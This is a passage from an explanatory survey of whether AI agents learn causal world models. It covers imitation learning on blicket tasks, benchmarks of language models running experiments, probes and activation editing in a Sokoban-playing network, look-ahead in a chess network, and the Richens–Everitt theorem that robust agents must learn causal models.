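Here μ is the difference between the hidden cause's expected value when someone else takes the action and when the agent itself does. V and γ describe how, and how strongly, the hidden cause affects the outcome.

In the five-variable task, μ is zero while the expert runs its tests, because the expert picks its starting variable and the signs at random. Its choice depends on the hidden graph when it later pursues the goal, but by then the imitator too can infer most of what matters about the graph from the tests. This meets Ortega and colleagues' condition for avoiding self-delusion. The imitator can also run its own tests on a new graph, so it doesn't have to guess what an expert would have known.

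Behavioural cloning did much worse in an earlier experiment with a blicket detector, a device from developmental psychology that lights up when the right objects are placed on it. Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, gave agents a simulated detector and three objects, some of which were "blickets". Lighting the detector took one blicket under an "or" rule and two under an "and" rule. Agents could try combinations of objects before a quiz on which ones were blickets. They gained a point for each blicket they identified and lost a point for each mistake.

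The cloned policies averaged between −0.16 and 0.22, against a target of 3. A decision transformer, which uses the episode so far to choose actions associated with high reward, scored between 0.14 and 0.74 without forced exploration. With random training data and 15 forced steps of exploration before the quiz, it scored 2.37.

This result is weaker evidence against passive learning than it looks. The recordings came from random agents or from reinforcement learners that explored too little, so the policy had no expert experimenter to copy. An agent that answers the quiz at random should score about zero, and so should a faithful imitation of it. The cloned policy was also a small feedforward network. Kosoy and colleagues think it failed because it copied actions from situations that looked the same but followed different rules. A policy that remembered its earlier tests could have told these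 situations apart.

Kosoy and colleagues also trained reinforcement learners with memory, which did well on familiar combinations of rules and blickets but badly on combinations missing from training. They suspect that the agents had mostly memorised the answers. This failure isn't surprising, since there were only six combinations and Lampinen and colleagues found overfitting even with 195 graph structures. Children come to the task with far more varied experience. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children explored a new machine in many different ways, and the machines they had already seen influenced their exploration.

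### Demonstrators who don't experiment

Most recordings show people or machines pursuing goals rather than running experiments. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) examines whether random variation in such behaviour could substitute for experiments. Several simulated agents had to coordinate, for example by letting one another pass in a narrow corridor. Each agent acted at random with probability σ and otherwise followed its expert policy. Ghosh used a causal discovery algorithm to estimate which variables influenced which, then trained networks to predict the next state, weighting each input by the strength of the evidence for its causal links.

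As σ rose, the estimated graphs became more accurate in all three environments. The networks also became better at predicting what would happen under adversarial behaviour, with errors falling by up to two orders of magnitude. The randomness apparently improved the graphs and the predictions separately, since the correlation between the two disappeared once Ghosh took σ into account. A network without a graph also predicted as well as one with a graph when both had the same data. However, the graph did help when the networks received only part of the state.

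"Implicit" in the title means that nobody had to supply a causal graph in advance. The networks are explicit world models, trained to predict the next state, so a cloned policy might not learn the same things. The results do show that demonstrations can contain the necessary information if some of the actions vary for reasons unrelated to the situation.

More randomness did not help when Ghosh rearranged the rooms. At σ = 0.01, the median error in the rearranged rooms was 1.9 times the error in the original layout, and at σ = 0.99 it was 5.3 times. Part of the increase in this ratio could reflect lower errors in the original layout. Random actions can also disrupt the cooperation that the recordings are supposed to show, particularly in the corridor.

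### Language models that run experiments

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, including accounts of experiments, so they are natural subjects for a test of passive learning. Lampinen and colleagues turned the odd-one-out task into text and gave it to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022 trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four complete example games, in which only two of the three features mattered. Chinchilla then had to play a game in which the third feature mattered.

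Chinchilla succeeded reliably only if the examples included both explanations and written-out reasoning, though either one alone helped. The order of the experiments was also important. In the main test, the expert in the examples always tested colour, then shape, then texture. When the expert instead stopped testing after finding the right feature, Chinchilla did drastically worse on games where texture mattered. Texture came last, so none of those examples showed the expert testing it.

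Newer models need less help with small problems. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), a 2025 study found that language-model agents reliably worked out "or" rules on the blicket task but failed on "and" rules, a bias that human adults share. "And" rules are harder because if A and B together light up the machine, the cause could be A alone, B alone or the combination. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), Samiei, Yiu and colleagues let people and models choose their own tests on a machine with four objects. Two of the objects were blickets in the models' trials. The table shows how often people and models identified both the blickets and the rule.

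| | "Or" rule | "And" rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Human adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |

Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models fell short of the best people on "and" rules. But they defined the best people as those with perfect scores, and GPT-5 did better than the average participant on both rules.

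Larger problems are still difficult. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 15 experiments to repair a failing system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, with about 25 controls. Success required both a working repair and a correct account of the cause. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. On the repair alone, GPT-6 Astra reached 53%, barely ahead of the 51% for a script that ranks controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tests them.

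Chen and colleagues also examined where the investigations stopped. The two GPT-6 models tested a relevant control in the helpful direction about 90% of the time, but they tried a repair that fully worked in only about half of their investigations. The rest usually lacked the right dose or a second control. The 12 models recommended a working repair 95% of the time once they had tried it. Memory was part of the problem for some models. GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 41% to 56% when it could see the full history of its investigation instead of its own notes.

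Two benchmarks of slightly older models found similar weaknesses. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) scored how accurately agents recovered the arrows of a graph. A standard causal discovery algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 42.7%, compared with 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22.9% for GPT-5.4 and 23.6% for randomly drawn graphs. The paper presents these results mainly as a check on the benchmark. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 solved 92% of tasks using only observational data on six variables, but scored just 0.471 out of 1 on recovering the arrows.

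### Knowing a cause and knowing how to find one

A policy can encode a particular causal structure, such as which button opens a door, or a procedure for discovering that structure. Like the quiz agent, the five-variable agent stores the procedure in its weights, and only its activations can reflect a new graph. A researcher who probed the activations before the agent's first test would find no causal model of that graph, however good the agent was at discovering one.

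Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Discovery Bench* that language-model agents can have one of the two kinds of knowledge without the other. The agents had to identify the direct causes of an outcome within a data-collection budget. This calls for controlled experiments, which change one variable while holding the others fixed. Otherwise, if A influences B and B influences the outcome, A can look like a direct cause.

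With 125 times the budget, an agent's rate of finding exactly the right causes rose from 17% to 78%, yet it ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of episodes, so it often got the structure right without a sound procedure. Other models ran controlled experiments and still sometimes got the causes wrong. When Liu and colleagues gave three other models a written five-step procedure, the models went from no controlled experiments to between 2.7 and 4.5 per episode, but found exactly the right causes only 87%, 73% and 40% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, which ran such experiments without instructions, found exactly the right causes 100% of the time.

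Liu and colleagues conclude that instructions can produce the behaviour but not the capability. This conclusion seems too strong, because two other models ran controlled experiments without being told to but scored only 60% and 53%, lower than two of the models that followed instructions.

Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of errors across all models to the design of experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when it received results from controlled experiments, compared with 9 of 15 when the results came from uncontrolled ones. The imitators in Lampinen and colleagues' study never had to devise a good procedure, because their expert always demonstrated a suitable set of tests. They learned to apply the expert's procedure to new graphs.

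## Action effects inside a Sokoban-playing network

The agents in the last two sections mostly had to infer a new causal structure in every episode. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the rules never change, so a network can learn the effects of its actions once and store that knowledge in its weights. Researchers have analyzed one type of Sokoban-playing network in unusual detail and found weights that encode where a box goes when the player pushes it.

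### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small grid with walls and has to push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck, and the player can no longer win unless that corner is a target.

A mistaken push in Sokoban may not reduce the agent's reward at the time. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave their agent 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for finishing the level and −0.01 for every step. An agent that always takes the nearest reward may push a box onto a target at the mouth of a corridor and block its own path to another box at the far end. To avoid this, it has to consider what a push will make impossible many moves later.

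Their agent was a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a model-free architecture that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent network like the LSTM in the causal-graph quiz, but its memory has the same layout as the board. This DRC has three layers, each of which holds 32 numbers for every square. A channel is one of these numbers taken across the whole board. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers on that square and its neighbours using small grids of weights called kernels, which are the same for every square. The DRC runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick.

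Although it is model-free, the DRC behaves as if it plans. Bush and colleagues point out that DRC agents have outperformed MuZero, which plans with an explicit learned model, at Sokoban. DRC agents also solve more levels if the experimenter makes them stand still for a few steps at the start, which gives them extra ticks. But a large collection of learned reactions might produce the same behaviour, so Bush and colleagues examined the network's internals.

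### Reading plans from the activations

Bush and colleagues trained their DRC for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does.

They guessed that the network would store a plan square by square, and trained linear probes to predict two things about each square: the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Either answer could also be "never". The simplest probes used only the 32 activations at the square in question, while others used the surrounding 3 × 3 patch. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of probe on the raw board.

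The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. A perfect score is 1. The ranges cover the four directions and, for the network, all three layers.

| Predicted direction | Network, one square | Raw board, one square | Network, 3 × 3 | Raw board, 3 × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next box push | 0.80–0.93 | 0–0.31 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.40–0.42 |
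| Agent's next entry | 0.72–0.84 | 0–0.23 | 0.85–0.87 | 0.33–0.35 |

The comparison slightly favors the network, because a square of the raw board shows only what it contains, such as a wall or a box, while the network's activations at that square already include information from elsewhere. This also makes the result interesting, because the network itself must have related each square to the rest of the level. Widening the probe helped much less with the network than with the raw board, which suggests that the network stores most of its information about a square at that square.

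Probing also gives evidence against the idea that the network stores its plan as a list of moves. If it did, a probe should be able to predict the agent's action one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. But probes given a whole layer did only slightly better at this than probes given the raw board. The plan seems to be more like a map marked with directions.

### Plans that improve with time

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded arrows after each tick, they saw several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Some early routes were impossible. In one level, the first plan sent a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked the agent's way to another box and target. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route that kept the corridor open. In other levels, the initial plan sent two boxes to the same target, and a later plan redirected one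 of them.

These examples come from hand-built levels, so they show what can happen but not how often. For a broader test, the team made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes. Over the 15 extra ticks, the decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour more and more closely. That alone could mean the agent was settling on a decision, good or bad.

A further experiment makes this explanation less likely. The team built levels with a target at the mouth of a corridor and another box and target at the far end. The obvious first move pushes a nearby box onto the first target and blocks the corridor. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half the levels without extra time. When it was 14 squares long, the agent needed three steps of standing still to do as well. A process that extends a route square by square should take longer in a longer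 corridor, but it's hard to see why fixed reactions would.

### Making the agent take the long way round

Bush and colleagues also edited the activations, because decoding a plan doesn't show that the agent uses it. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent chose the short route in both sets.

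A linear probe has a vector of weights w for each answer it can give. Adding this vector to the activations g at a square should make the network represent that answer there:

g′ = g + w

The team added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent took the long route and still solved the level. The table compares the success rates, in percent, with those for random vectors of similar size.

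| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, though their results varied widely between draws. Disturbing the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent take the long one. The probe vectors did far better in most cases. When the team decoded the plan after an edit, the arrows followed the long route.

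An improvement is harder to explain as a side effect of disturbance, so the team used 200 corridor levels that the agent never solved without extra time. Adding a vector representing entry into the corridor, or a push that moves the blocking box aside, let the agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed. The best layer depended on the edit. In layer 2, changing the agent's path worked well, but changing only the box's route did no better than adding random vectors.

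These experiments provide strong evidence that the agent uses its plan, but weaker evidence about whether it has a causal model. The decoded arrows show what the agent is going to do and where the boxes will go as a result. An arrow pointing left on a box does not show where the box would go if the agent pushed it up instead. Determining that requires knowing how the network builds the plan.

### Channels for moves and kernels for their effects

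Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a separately trained DRC of the same design. They examined its 96 channels directly and found that many can be interpreted without a probe. For example, some channels are active on exactly the squares from which a box will later be pushed right. They call such channels path channels, and counted 59 of them for the movements of boxes, the agent, or both. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others the more distant future, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

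To check the labels, the team erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step. The solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%. Editing the box channels to make the agent choose a different move worked 86.3% of the time, slightly more often than editing along a probe's direction. Editing the channels for the agent's own movements worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan, much like the misleading linear probes in the first section.

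The kernels between these channels do the actual planning. Let R(x, y) be the activation for "push the box right from column x, row y", and D(x, y) the same for "push it down", with rows numbered from the top. Leaving out the LSTM's gates, the update for R is roughly

R(x, y) ← w₁R(x−1, y) + w₂R(x+1, y) + w₃D(x, y−1) − obstacles − rival directions

The w₁ term extends a route forward. A box pushed right from column x−1 lands in column x, so the next push could start there. The w₂ term extends a route backward. If the plan includes a push right from column x+1, a push right from column x can get the box there. The w₃ term lets a route turn, since a box pushed down from row y−1 lands in row y and could then go right. This term is weaker than w₁, so the network tends to continue straight while it can.

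### A short path, step by step

The following small board shows how these parts work together. Walls lie below row 3 and to the right of column c. The squares above row 1 and to the left of column a are free, so the player can get behind the box.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | box | floor | floor |
| 2 | floor | wall | wall |
| 3 | floor | floor | target |

In idealised form, the network would proceed like this:

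1. The box activates "down" and "right" at a1. The target activates "right" at b3, because a box pushed right from b3 would land on it.
2. The forward kernel carries "down" from a1 to a2, and "right" from a1 to b1. The backward kernel carries "right" from b3 to a3.
3. A box pushed down from a2 would land on a3, where the wall below stops it from going further. The turn kernel therefore activates "right" at a3. The route from the target has already reached that square, so the two halves join.
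4. Along the top row, "right" spreads to c1 and meets a wall. The wall contributes a negative value, which the backward kernel passes to b1 and then to a1.
5. At a1, "down" is now stronger than "right" and suppresses it.

The finished plan has "down" at a1 and a2, and "right" at a3 and b3. The real network uses several channels for each direction and spreads the computation over layers and ticks.

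Taufeeque and colleagues tested the pruning in step 4 by turning the negative values at obstacles positive. In one large level, the plan then ran straight through a wall. Across 512 levels, this change kept the adjacent part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels but only 48.9% for the short-term channels, perhaps because negative values in the short-term channels also help choose between directions. They tested the competition in step 5 by cutting the kernels that connect "down" with "right" in a level with two equally good routes. Both routes then stayed active.

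This account also let the team improve the network. It had trained on 10 × 10 boards, including the surrounding wall, and failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15 because the plan faded before it reached the box. Multiplying the memory-update kernels by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. The team also found path channels and similar extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run.

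### Why this counts as part of a transition model

Taufeeque and colleagues say the DRC has learned some components of a transition model. They point to the extension kernels, which put activation on the square a move would lead to, and to the negative values, which mark impossible moves, such as pushing a box into a wall.

This description seems fair, and it partly answers the doubt about the decoded plans. In the example above, the network computes where the box would go if the agent pushed it right along the top row, though the agent never does. The kernels therefore encode the effects of possible actions as well as chosen ones. In the terms of the first section, they encode something close to the result of do(push right).

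The network doesn't keep this knowledge separate from its preferences, however. A strong activation in a path channel can mean both that a push is possible and that it leads somewhere useful, which is why Taufeeque and colleagues compare the channels to a Q-function. They demonstrated this by placing two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, but it chose the shorter one when the longer route's gap was increased to three squares. It apparently takes whichever route connects first with enough strength, which is normally the shorter one. A planner with an explicit transition model could count the steps in each route and compare them.

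Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels. They also can't yet explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why slightly moving an obstacle or the agent sometimes changes the plan for no good reason.

### What the designers supplied

The DRC was unusually well suited to learning this. Its memory has one position for each square, its kernels reach only the neighbouring squares, and the same kernels apply across the whole board. This matches Sokoban, where a push affects only neighbouring squares and works the same way everywhere. The network still had to learn which shift goes with which move and what blocks it, but its architecture had already greatly narrowed the possibilities. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that a network without this layout might learn something quite different.

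The conclusion is also limited because Sokoban's rules never change. A push always moves a box by one square, so the agent never had to find out what a push does in a particular level. If boxes instead slid until they hit something, the kernels would presumably still extend routes one square at a time. The DRC has learned one set of rules, and there is no evidence here that it could learn another without further training.

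Bush and colleagues did change the levels, though not the rules. They showed five examples of each of several changes:

- With five or six boxes and targets instead of four, the network still formed plans that connected them.
- When a wall appeared across a planned route, the network found another route in all five examples.
- When a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, it switched in three examples and kept to the old route in two. Bush and colleagues suggest that it may treat some routes as finished and stop searching.
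- When they removed the agent from the board altogether, the network still planned routes for the boxes, although it sometimes lost the plan many steps later.

The new walls provide the best evidence that the network derives its routes from the current board rather than memorising them. The levels without an agent are harder to interpret. Bush and colleagues take them as evidence of a search that connects boxes with targets whatever else is on the board. They may well be right, but no box can move without an agent to push it, so the correct prediction would have been "never" everywhere. The network seems to represent where a push would send a box without always accounting for whether an agent is there to push it.

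### Other networks and another game

Preliminary results suggest that this kind of planning doesn't depend on the DRC's repeated ticks. Bush and colleagues trained a version with nine layers and a single tick per move, which makes it a fairly ordinary recurrent network. It solved 94.2% of unseen levels, and both the probes and the edits worked in some of its layers.

They also tried a ResNet, a 24-block feedforward network with no memory. It has to build its plan within one pass, and the probes suggest that it does so from layer to layer. The probes' predictions of box movements improved until about block 10, and those of the agent's path until about block 16, so the network may plan the box movements first. It had a complete plan by block 10 in two of four example levels. Editing the activations worked best in the first block, even though the probes were more accurate in later blocks. Both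 networks needed edits four times as strong as the original DRC did. The ResNet shares the DRC's main advantage because it is also convolutional and keeps the layout of the board through all its blocks.

Mini PacMan is a harder test than Sokoban because parts of the environment move by themselves. The agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Bush and colleagues first probed for the agent's future path, as they had in Sokoban, and found little. Probing for only the next 16 steps worked better, and the decoded squares tended to form connected paths, often towards a pill or a ghost the agent could eat. The team thinks that even this measure only correlates with whatever the agent uses to plan. They did not edit the activations in this game, so it remains unclear whether the agent uses the information the probes decoded.

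### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares and chooses a move in a single pass.

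The study used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. Each puzzle has one winning line, which consists of the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move, sometimes followed by more. If the network looks ahead, the square where that third move lands should matter before anyone has moved.

The team tested this with activation patching, replacing activations one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position, such as one with a piece added or removed. Patching the third move's destination in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

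Other results show how the information travels:

- One attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting that single connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections had a much smaller effect.
- Some heads follow the moves of a particular piece. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads can carry information about what a rook on its new square would attack. Blocking this information reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles the team tested.
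- A probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

The second result is the closest parallel to the DRC's kernels because it concerns what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached. The designers also supplied some of the rules here, by giving the network a list, for each square, of the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move.

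The Leela network is also weaker evidence about learning from reward, because it learned to imitate the results of an earlier Leela network's searches through possible moves. Its training examples therefore already reflected look-ahead, while the DRC learned only from rewards.

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play in positions chosen to need look-ahead, and did not test whether the network compares alternative lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position.

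### When the network finds the move and plays another

Knowledge can influence a network's output without determining it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that the same chess network would choose after each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer, but another move ranked first by the end. They collected 8,648 such cases, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and that met the same criteria.

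The look-ahead experiments gave much the same results on puzzles the network failed to solve. The third move's destination was still unusually important, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Cutting the connection that carries information back from the third move made the correct first move less likely. The network therefore used the result of its look-ahead, but something else outweighed it.

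Sandmann and colleagues think a learned preference for safe play is responsible for the lost solutions. The winning move involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Editing layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 519 that the original had missed but failed 129 that the original had solved. The preference is probably sensible in ordinary games and harmful in puzzles built around exceptions. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search that generates training targets, and it put 93.1% of the weight on the correct move, so the training objective didn't favor the safe one.

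A similar failure could occur in any policy that combines knowledge of action effects with simpler habits. If an agent makes a move with bad consequences, its behaviour alone can't show whether it failed to predict them or predicted them and chose the move anyway.

### Beyond board games

Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in a general environment. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) found in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* that even agents with explicit world models can earn high reward while predicting the dynamics badly, so reward would be a poor measure of whether an agent had learned to plan.

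Bush and colleagues believe their method could work for any model-free agent. In Breakout, for instance, a researcher might probe for the bricks that the agent will remove with its next ten hits, then try to make it drill through a different part of the wall. But the researcher has to guess which concepts the agent uses to plan. In Sokoban and chess, the squares of the board suggested both what to look for and where. Researchers have far fewer clues when an agent controls a robot's joints or explores a world with no fixed set of objects. If a probe finds nothing in such an agent, the agent may have no plan, or the researcher may have probed for the wrong concept, as happened at first with Mini PacMan.

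## The theorem that robust agents must learn a causal model

The Sokoban and chess studies depended on guessing which concepts a network uses. A mathematical argument can avoid this guess by deriving what an agent must know from how it behaves. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it keeps performing well under a large enough range of changes to that environment. The proof assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or training. It uses only the agent's choices, so it concerns causal knowledge that is recoverable from behaviour.

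The result was not obvious, because neural networks have useful tendencies, such as a preference for simple functions, that might have let an agent adapt without any causal knowledge. Earlier theory had worked out which causal knowledge an agent needs, but only for agents that have nothing but causal assumptions to rely on.

### Decisions in a causal graph

Richens and Everitt represent a task as a causal influence diagram, which is a causal Bayesian network with two special nodes, the agent's decision D and its utility U, a number that measures how good the outcome is. The other nodes are chance variables, which the environment determines. Arrows into D show what the agent observes before it decides. The chance variables must include all common causes, but the agent doesn't have to observe them all. For example, a doctor deciding whether to give pain relief may see symptoms but not the diseases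 causing them.

The theorem models changes to the environment as local interventions, which replace a variable's value v with f(v), where f is a fixed function that doesn't depend on any other variable. Examples include setting a variable to a constant and moving an object two squares to the right. The function can't depend on other variables because an intervention that made Y depend on X would create a loop if Y already caused X. Defining such an intervention would therefore require knowing the causal graph, which the proof is meant to recover.

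A mixture of local interventions applies one of them, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. For instance, it might set X to 1 in 30% of cases and leave X unchanged in the rest. Mixtures can produce any distribution over the chance variables. Richens and Everitt also allow changes that hide some of the agent's inputs.

They make two main assumptions about the task:

- The decision does not affect any chance variable that influences the utility. Image classification meets this condition, because the label a classifier chooses doesn't alter the picture. A robot moving through a room does not.
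- The best policy depends on the distribution of the chance variables. Otherwise, one policy would be best whatever happened, and an agent could follow it without knowing anything about its environment.

### The three theorems

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that chooses an optimal policy under every mixture of local interventions. For almost all environments that meet the two assumptions, anyone who knows these policies, the chance variables and the utility function can compute the causal graph and its probabilities. The result covers every variable that influences the utility, including those that do so only because the agent observes them.

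Theorem 2 allows the agent to make mistakes, as long as its regret never exceeds a bound δ. The recovered model is then approximate, and for small δ the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ. The model may leave out weak causal links, but it contains no false ones.

Theorem 3 proves the converse, that the true causal model is enough to compute an optimal policy for any change of this kind. If the model is slightly inaccurate, the policy's regret grows in proportion to the inaccuracy. The result holds for any utility that depends on the modelled variables, so an agent that is robust in one task has the information needed for many others in the same environment.

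Richens and Everitt imagine two diseases that doctors can treat but not observe. The diseases affect how well patients respond to pain relief, so a good doctor prescribes pain relief differently once a treatment has removed one of them. Someone who watched only these prescriptions, under enough different treatments, could work out how common each disease is and whether one causes the other.

"Almost all" means that the environments for which the theorem fails occupy zero volume in the space whose coordinates are the probabilities and utilities that define an environment. An environment drawn from any smooth distribution therefore has zero probability of being one of them. In one such exception, X changes only how widely Y varies, while the expected utility depends only on Y's average, so none of the agent's choices could reveal the effect of X.

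The words "almost all" do not guarantee that the theorem covers games with deterministic rules. The probabilities in these games are all exactly 0 or 1, so the games also occupy zero volume.

### Reading a probability from a change of guess

A small guessing task shows how the proof works. A variable Y is either 0 or 1, and the agent earns 1 for guessing it correctly and 0 otherwise. Another variable, X, may influence Y. The agent observes neither variable, but a tester tells it about every intervention. The tester sees only the agent's guesses.

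The tester first wants to know p, the probability that Y is 1 when someone sets X to 1. If the agent guesses 1 under do(X=1), the tester learns only that p is at least 0.5. To measure p, the tester mixes in an intervention that favours the opposite guess. With probability q, Y follows its original mechanism, and otherwise the tester sets it to 0. The probability that Y is 1 is now qp, so an optimal agent guesses 1 only when qp is at least 1/2. Its guess therefore flips at

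q = 1/(2p)

If the guess flips at q = 0.625, then p = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

The tester then sets X to 0, and the agent guesses 0. This time the tester mixes in do(Y=1). If p is now the probability that Y is 1 under do(X=0), the guess flips at q = 1/(2(1 − p)), so a flip at 0.714 gives p = 0.3. The table shows some of the agent's guesses.

| q | Guess under do(X=1), mixed with do(Y=0) | Guess under do(X=0), mixed with do(Y=1) |
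|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

Setting X to 1 instead of 0 raises the probability that Y is 1 from 0.3 to 0.8, so X causes Y. If the two were merely correlated, the probability would be the same for both settings.

The tester can now find out how often X is 1 without ever observing it. Suppose the tester leaves X alone, mixes in do(Y=0) again, and sees the guess flip at 0.833. This means that Y is normally 1 with probability 0.6. Since

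0.6 = 0.8 × P(X=1) + 0.3 × (1 − P(X=1))

X must be 1 with probability 0.6. The general proof works backwards from the utility in much the same way. It derives the probabilities for variables that affect the utility directly, then uses them to derive the probabilities for the causes of those variables, and so on. It separates direct causes from indirect ones by changing one variable at a time while holding the others fixed.

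Richens and Everitt also give a simple way to locate the flip. The tester draws q at random between 0 and 1 many times and counts how often the agent makes the guess that suits the mixed-in intervention. In the example, the agent makes this guess whenever q is below the flip point, so the share of draws that lead to this guess estimates the flip point.

### What imperfect agents reveal

Near the flip point, both guesses are almost equally good, so an imperfect agent can flip a little too early or too late. Suppose its regret in the guessing task never exceeds 0.05. If it flips at 0.625 under do(X=1), the tester can conclude only that p is between 0.76 and 0.84. If it flips at 0.714 under do(X=0), the range is about 0.27 to 0.34.

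These ranges don't overlap, so the tester can still be certain that X influences Y. If the estimates had been 0.80 and 0.78, the ranges would have overlapped, and the algorithm would have left out the arrow from X to Y. This is why the algorithm in Theorem 2 can miss weak causes without adding false ones.

A loose bound on regret implies nothing about what the agent knows. In this task, an agent that guesses at random is right half the time whatever the tester does, so its regret never exceeds 0.5.

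Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with a binary decision and two hidden binary variables, one of which influenced the other. Errors in the recovered models increased with the regret bound, but apparently less than proportionally. When the bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any intervention, the method still identified the correct causal structure in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for random guessing.

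This shows that the method can tolerate sizeable mistakes, but the test was fairly easy. It used a program rather than a trained agent. The program computed the best decision and chose at random whenever both decisions met the regret bound. Random mistakes on either side of the flip point tend to cancel when the tester averages over many questions, but a trained network's mistakes might consistently fall on one side. The environments were also very small.

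### Limits on what training data can teach

The theorems have consequences for training even if nobody queries the agent. Suppose a program learns to predict a disease from a symptom, using records of how often the two occur together. In general, such records fit both a graph in which the disease causes the symptom and one in which the symptom causes the disease. But the two graphs imply different predictions after an intervention. If the disease causes the symptom and a drug suppresses the symptom, the disease is as common as before, and the absence of the symptom is no longer evidence against the disease.

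A program guaranteed to predict well after every such change would reveal which graph was correct. The records do not contain this information, so no learning method can guarantee such predictions from the records alone. The guarantee requires additional assumptions or data from changed environments. Even data without diagnoses can help, because if an intervention on the disease changes how common the symptom is, the disease must influence the symptom.

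Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden in the task of adapting to new conditions. The example of the light and the tone in the first section poses the same problem.

### Every intervention, announced in advance

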